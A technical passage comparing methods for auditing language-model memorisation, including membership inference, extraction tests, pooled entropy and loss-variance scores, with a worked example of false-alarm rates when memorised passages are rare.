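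A membership inference attack is a test of whether a text was in the training data. The simplest treats a low loss as a sign that it was. Others subtract the loss of a second model or compare the text with slightly altered versions. These tests take little compute, since they need only the probabilities from one or a few forward passes. But *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), a position paper on the study of training, cites work in which such attacks on Pythia models barely did better than guessing. Its reasons include the size of the datasets, which the models saw only about once, and the many texts that partly overlap with the training data.

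A deeper problem, according to Xiong and colleagues, is that measuring how often a test wrongly flags a particular text requires an otherwise identical model trained without that text, and training one for each text is too expensive. They also describe a benchmark on which a new method seemed to succeed only because the seen and unseen texts came from different distributions. Both criticisms apply to LLC scores, and the second is much the same as the objection to the planted children's stories.

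Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Compressibility Quantifies LLM Memorization*, used a measure computed from the text instead of the model. They gave OLMo-1B the first 100 tokens of each of 240,000 training passages and counted the edits needed to turn its continuation into the true next 50 tokens. The entropy of a passage, which is low when it repeats a few tokens, had a correlation of only about 0.6 with the number of edits. When they pooled passages that needed the same number of edits, the correlation between pooled entropy and that number was 0.972. The pooled result shows what kind of text a model tends to memorise, but it cannot be used to flag a passage, because an auditor would have to run the extraction test first to know which pool the passage belongs to.

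An auditor with saved checkpoints can also track the loss on individual passages through training. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* does this for the Pythia models and finds that much of the memorisation in Pythia-1B happened early. Few developers release the checkpoints and training data that this method requires.

| Method | Access | Computation per text | What a positive result shows |
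|---|---|---|---|
| Per-example LLC or loss variance | Weights, sampling data and the text | Hundreds or thousands of forward passes, plus shared sampling steps | The loss on the text is sensitive to changes in the parameters |
| Correlation with trusted examples | Weights and trusted examples | About the same | The model processes the input differently from trusted ones |
| Extraction | Ability to prompt the model, and the text | One or more short continuations | The model can reproduce the text |
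| Membership inference | Token probabilities, often from a second model too | One or a few forward passes | The text may have been in the training data |
| Pooled entropy | Model and training data | One short continuation | Which kinds of text the model reproduces most closely |

### False alarms when memorisation is rare

Suppose an auditor checks a million passages, of which 1 in 1,000 is memorised. A detector that catches 90% of the memorised passages and wrongly flags 5% of the others correctly flags 900 passages and wrongly flags 49,950, so fewer than 2% of the flagged passages are memorised. For half of the flagged passages to be memorised at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

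This detector is better than the loss variance was on ImageNet. It would have an AUROC of about 0.98, compared with 0.958 for the loss variance, if the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width. The base rate is close to that of the ImageNet experiment, which had 1,000 mislabelled images among about 1.28 million, or slightly fewer than 1 in 1,000.

Many false alarms are acceptable if a second test can check them quickly. Keenan and colleagues propose such a system for anomalies, in which a fast monitor passes suspicious inputs to their slower method. Their method took about 12 seconds per input for Gemma 2 2B on an H100 GPU, and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B. At the Gemma rate, a million passages would take 139 days on one GPU. A 50-token extraction test needs about 50 passes through the model for each passage, whereas those timings are for 1,000 sampling draws, so an auditor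 looking for recited text should run the extraction test first. Sampling would be worth the compute only for memorisation that extraction cannot find, such as wrong image labels or passages that a model has stored but does not continue correctly from their opening words.
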